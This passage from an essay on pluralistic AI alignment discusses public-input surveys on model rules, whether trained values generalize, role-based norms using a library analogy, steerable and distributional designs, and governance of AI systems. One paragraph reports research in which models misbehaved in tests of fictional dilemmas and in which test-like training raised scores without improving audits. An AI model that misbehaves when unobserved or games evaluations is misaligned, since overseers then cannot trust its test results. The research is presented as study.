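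*Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports an OpenAI survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world compared possible answers to sensitive questions. Their judgements mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI revised some rules where they disagreed. Unlike the Anthropic experiment, the survey included people outside the United States, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which objections to accept.

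### Do written values carry over?

A constitution is useful only if it affects behaviour in situations its writers didn't foresee. Kutasov and colleagues gave some grounds for optimism in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

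Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, since teaching the reasons behind a rule can work better than drilling examples and still fail in many places. Neither source tested a principle about respecting different values, so a library would have to test whether a principle that held in English conversations also holds in Tigrinya.

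### Agreeing on a role

A good reference librarian finds a book on Catholic doctrine or atheism for whoever asks, keeps borrowing records private, and doesn't diagnose a reader's illness. The librarian can do all this without sharing a reader's values, or even knowing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticised treating preferences as values, propose that developers likewise align an AI system with standards for its social role that the people it affects have negotiated and could all accept.

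In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that people would agree on values if they reasoned well enough. They argue that people with lasting disagreements live together through conventions about what is appropriate in a given setting, and that an AI system should learn the conventions of each setting it works in. They also argue that communities should be able to adapt and keep revising those conventions.

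This approach requires the system to know much less about its users than modelling each person's values does. The library wouldn't have to record anyone's religion or politics. People also find it easier to agree on a role than on a moral theory, as the American participants' wish for an impartial chatbot suggests.

Existing norms can be unjust, however. Many public libraries in the segregated American South turned Black readers away, and an assistant that learned the norms there would have done the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that Black readers had no reason to accept that norm. But then somebody has to judge whether an agreement is fair, which takes more than observing local custom. New roles raise another problem. Librarians have had generations to work out their duties, while people have only just begun to argue about what a chatbot that acts as a friend owes its user.

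Roles also leave many choices open. A sensible norm for a librarian is to recommend books the reader will value, and following it requires knowing something about the reader. The two approaches work best together when the role sets limits on what the assistant may do and learn about people, and personal information guides its choices within those limits.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant numbers of people agree with it. These tests can give different results. Suppose 15 per cent of a town believes that a vaccine causes a disease, although careful studies have shown that it does not. The belief would count as reasonable because enough people hold it, despite the evidence against it, and an assistant that listed it as one view among several would mislead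 people. The paper acknowledges this risk of false balance and suggests showing how much support each answer has, though it notes that language models have been poor at expressing certainty.

On questions of value, there may be no evidence that could settle which views an assistant should include. Whoever decides will exclude somebody, and using experts is expensive and open to dispute. But an assistant that gives only one answer excludes more views. An advantage of the Overton aim is that the developer must state which views are included and excluded, so people can object.

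Steering raises the opposite worry, that the system will adopt a perspective too readily and too crudely. For example, *VISPA*'s pool of values includes face, karma, honour and spirituality as "non-WEIRD" moral values, meaning values from outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It also lists Ubuntu and Confucianism among its moral theories. This makes the pool broader than many, but six labels can't adequately represent the values of most of the world's people. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond strongly to a group's name by exaggerating differences that the group's members don't report.

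An AI system can avoid group labels by learning from individuals. *Spectrum Tuning* includes a test in which models are given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predict the next one. The tuned models were right 42 to 44 per cent of the time. This approach would carry less risk of stereotyping, but its predictions are often wrong, and it needs a record of what each person believes. For many purposes, asking the person would be simpler and more respectful.

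A steerable system might also adopt harmful values on request. *VISPA*'s pool contains toxicity and harmfulness alongside fairness and truthfulness, and the technique that strengthens fairness can also strengthen toxicity. A distributional system repeats hateful opinions even without a request, because it expresses each opinion as often as the population holds it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* recommends that developers allow steering only within limits. Isaiah Berlin's pluralism had limits too, and Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that respecting people's choices doesn't mean satisfying every preference. These limits apply to every user, so even a plural system needs some values that its users can't change.

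### Is pluralism neutral?

Those fixed values include pluralism itself. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* says that many modern societies regard the acceptance of competing values as a core value, which implies that some people and societies do not. A devout user who asks whether to work on the Sabbath may believe there is one correct answer. An assistant that replies with the views of five traditions treats the user's faith as one of several options, a view this user rejects.

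Steering helps here, because the reader can ask for an answer from within the tradition. But the reader's daughter can ask for a different one, and a parent who thinks the daughter should not have that choice will correctly see the design as favoring her. A defender of pluralism should admit this and argue that people who disagree deeply can share a public service fairly only if each may use it in their own way. Monists could accept that argument too, since it relies on fairness. Anyone who rejects it needs to explain why others should accept an assistant that enforces a single tradition.

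A system designed to promote people's well-being can also push them towards a narrow idea of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call this paternalism and distinguish it from guidance that people have chosen. If a reader asks the library's assistant to suggest fewer thrillers and more history for the next year, the assistant serves the reader's own goal by doing so. If the library made the same change without telling anyone, it would be imposing its own goal on readers.

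### Training or institutions?

All these replies leave somebody to decide matters such as where the limits lie, which groups count and what the assistant does without instructions. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a framework that economists use for cases where one person acts on another's behalf, as a manager does for shareholders. Alignment can fail because the system has the wrong objective, because people can't see what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things.

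The library could have all three problems at once. Its assistant pursues loans, the staff can't tell why it recommends a book, and the supplier, the council and the readers have different interests. Solving one problem doesn't solve the others. A perfectly transparent assistant with an excellent measure of the council's wishes could still serve Tigrinya readers badly. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom, and with what trade-offs, instead of just whether it is aligned.

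This argument is persuasive about who should decide, and the public-input experiments support it. Participants in both experiments could influence the rules, but the companies designed the process and had no duty to repeat it. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one, so that communities can set their own rules, as Te Hiku Media does for its Māori speech recogniser. But under local control, a majority can also neglect a minority, and most communities will still depend on a model that a large company built.

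Governance could not replace technical work, and LaCroix does not intend it to. A readers' panel could vote to make the assistant explain several views of a contested subject, but the vote would achieve little if the model covered only 30 per cent of those views. Equally, a supplier with an excellent steerable model could remove the Somali setting in its next update. To prevent that, the library would need a contract that gives the panel a say over such changes and the right to see the test results for each language.
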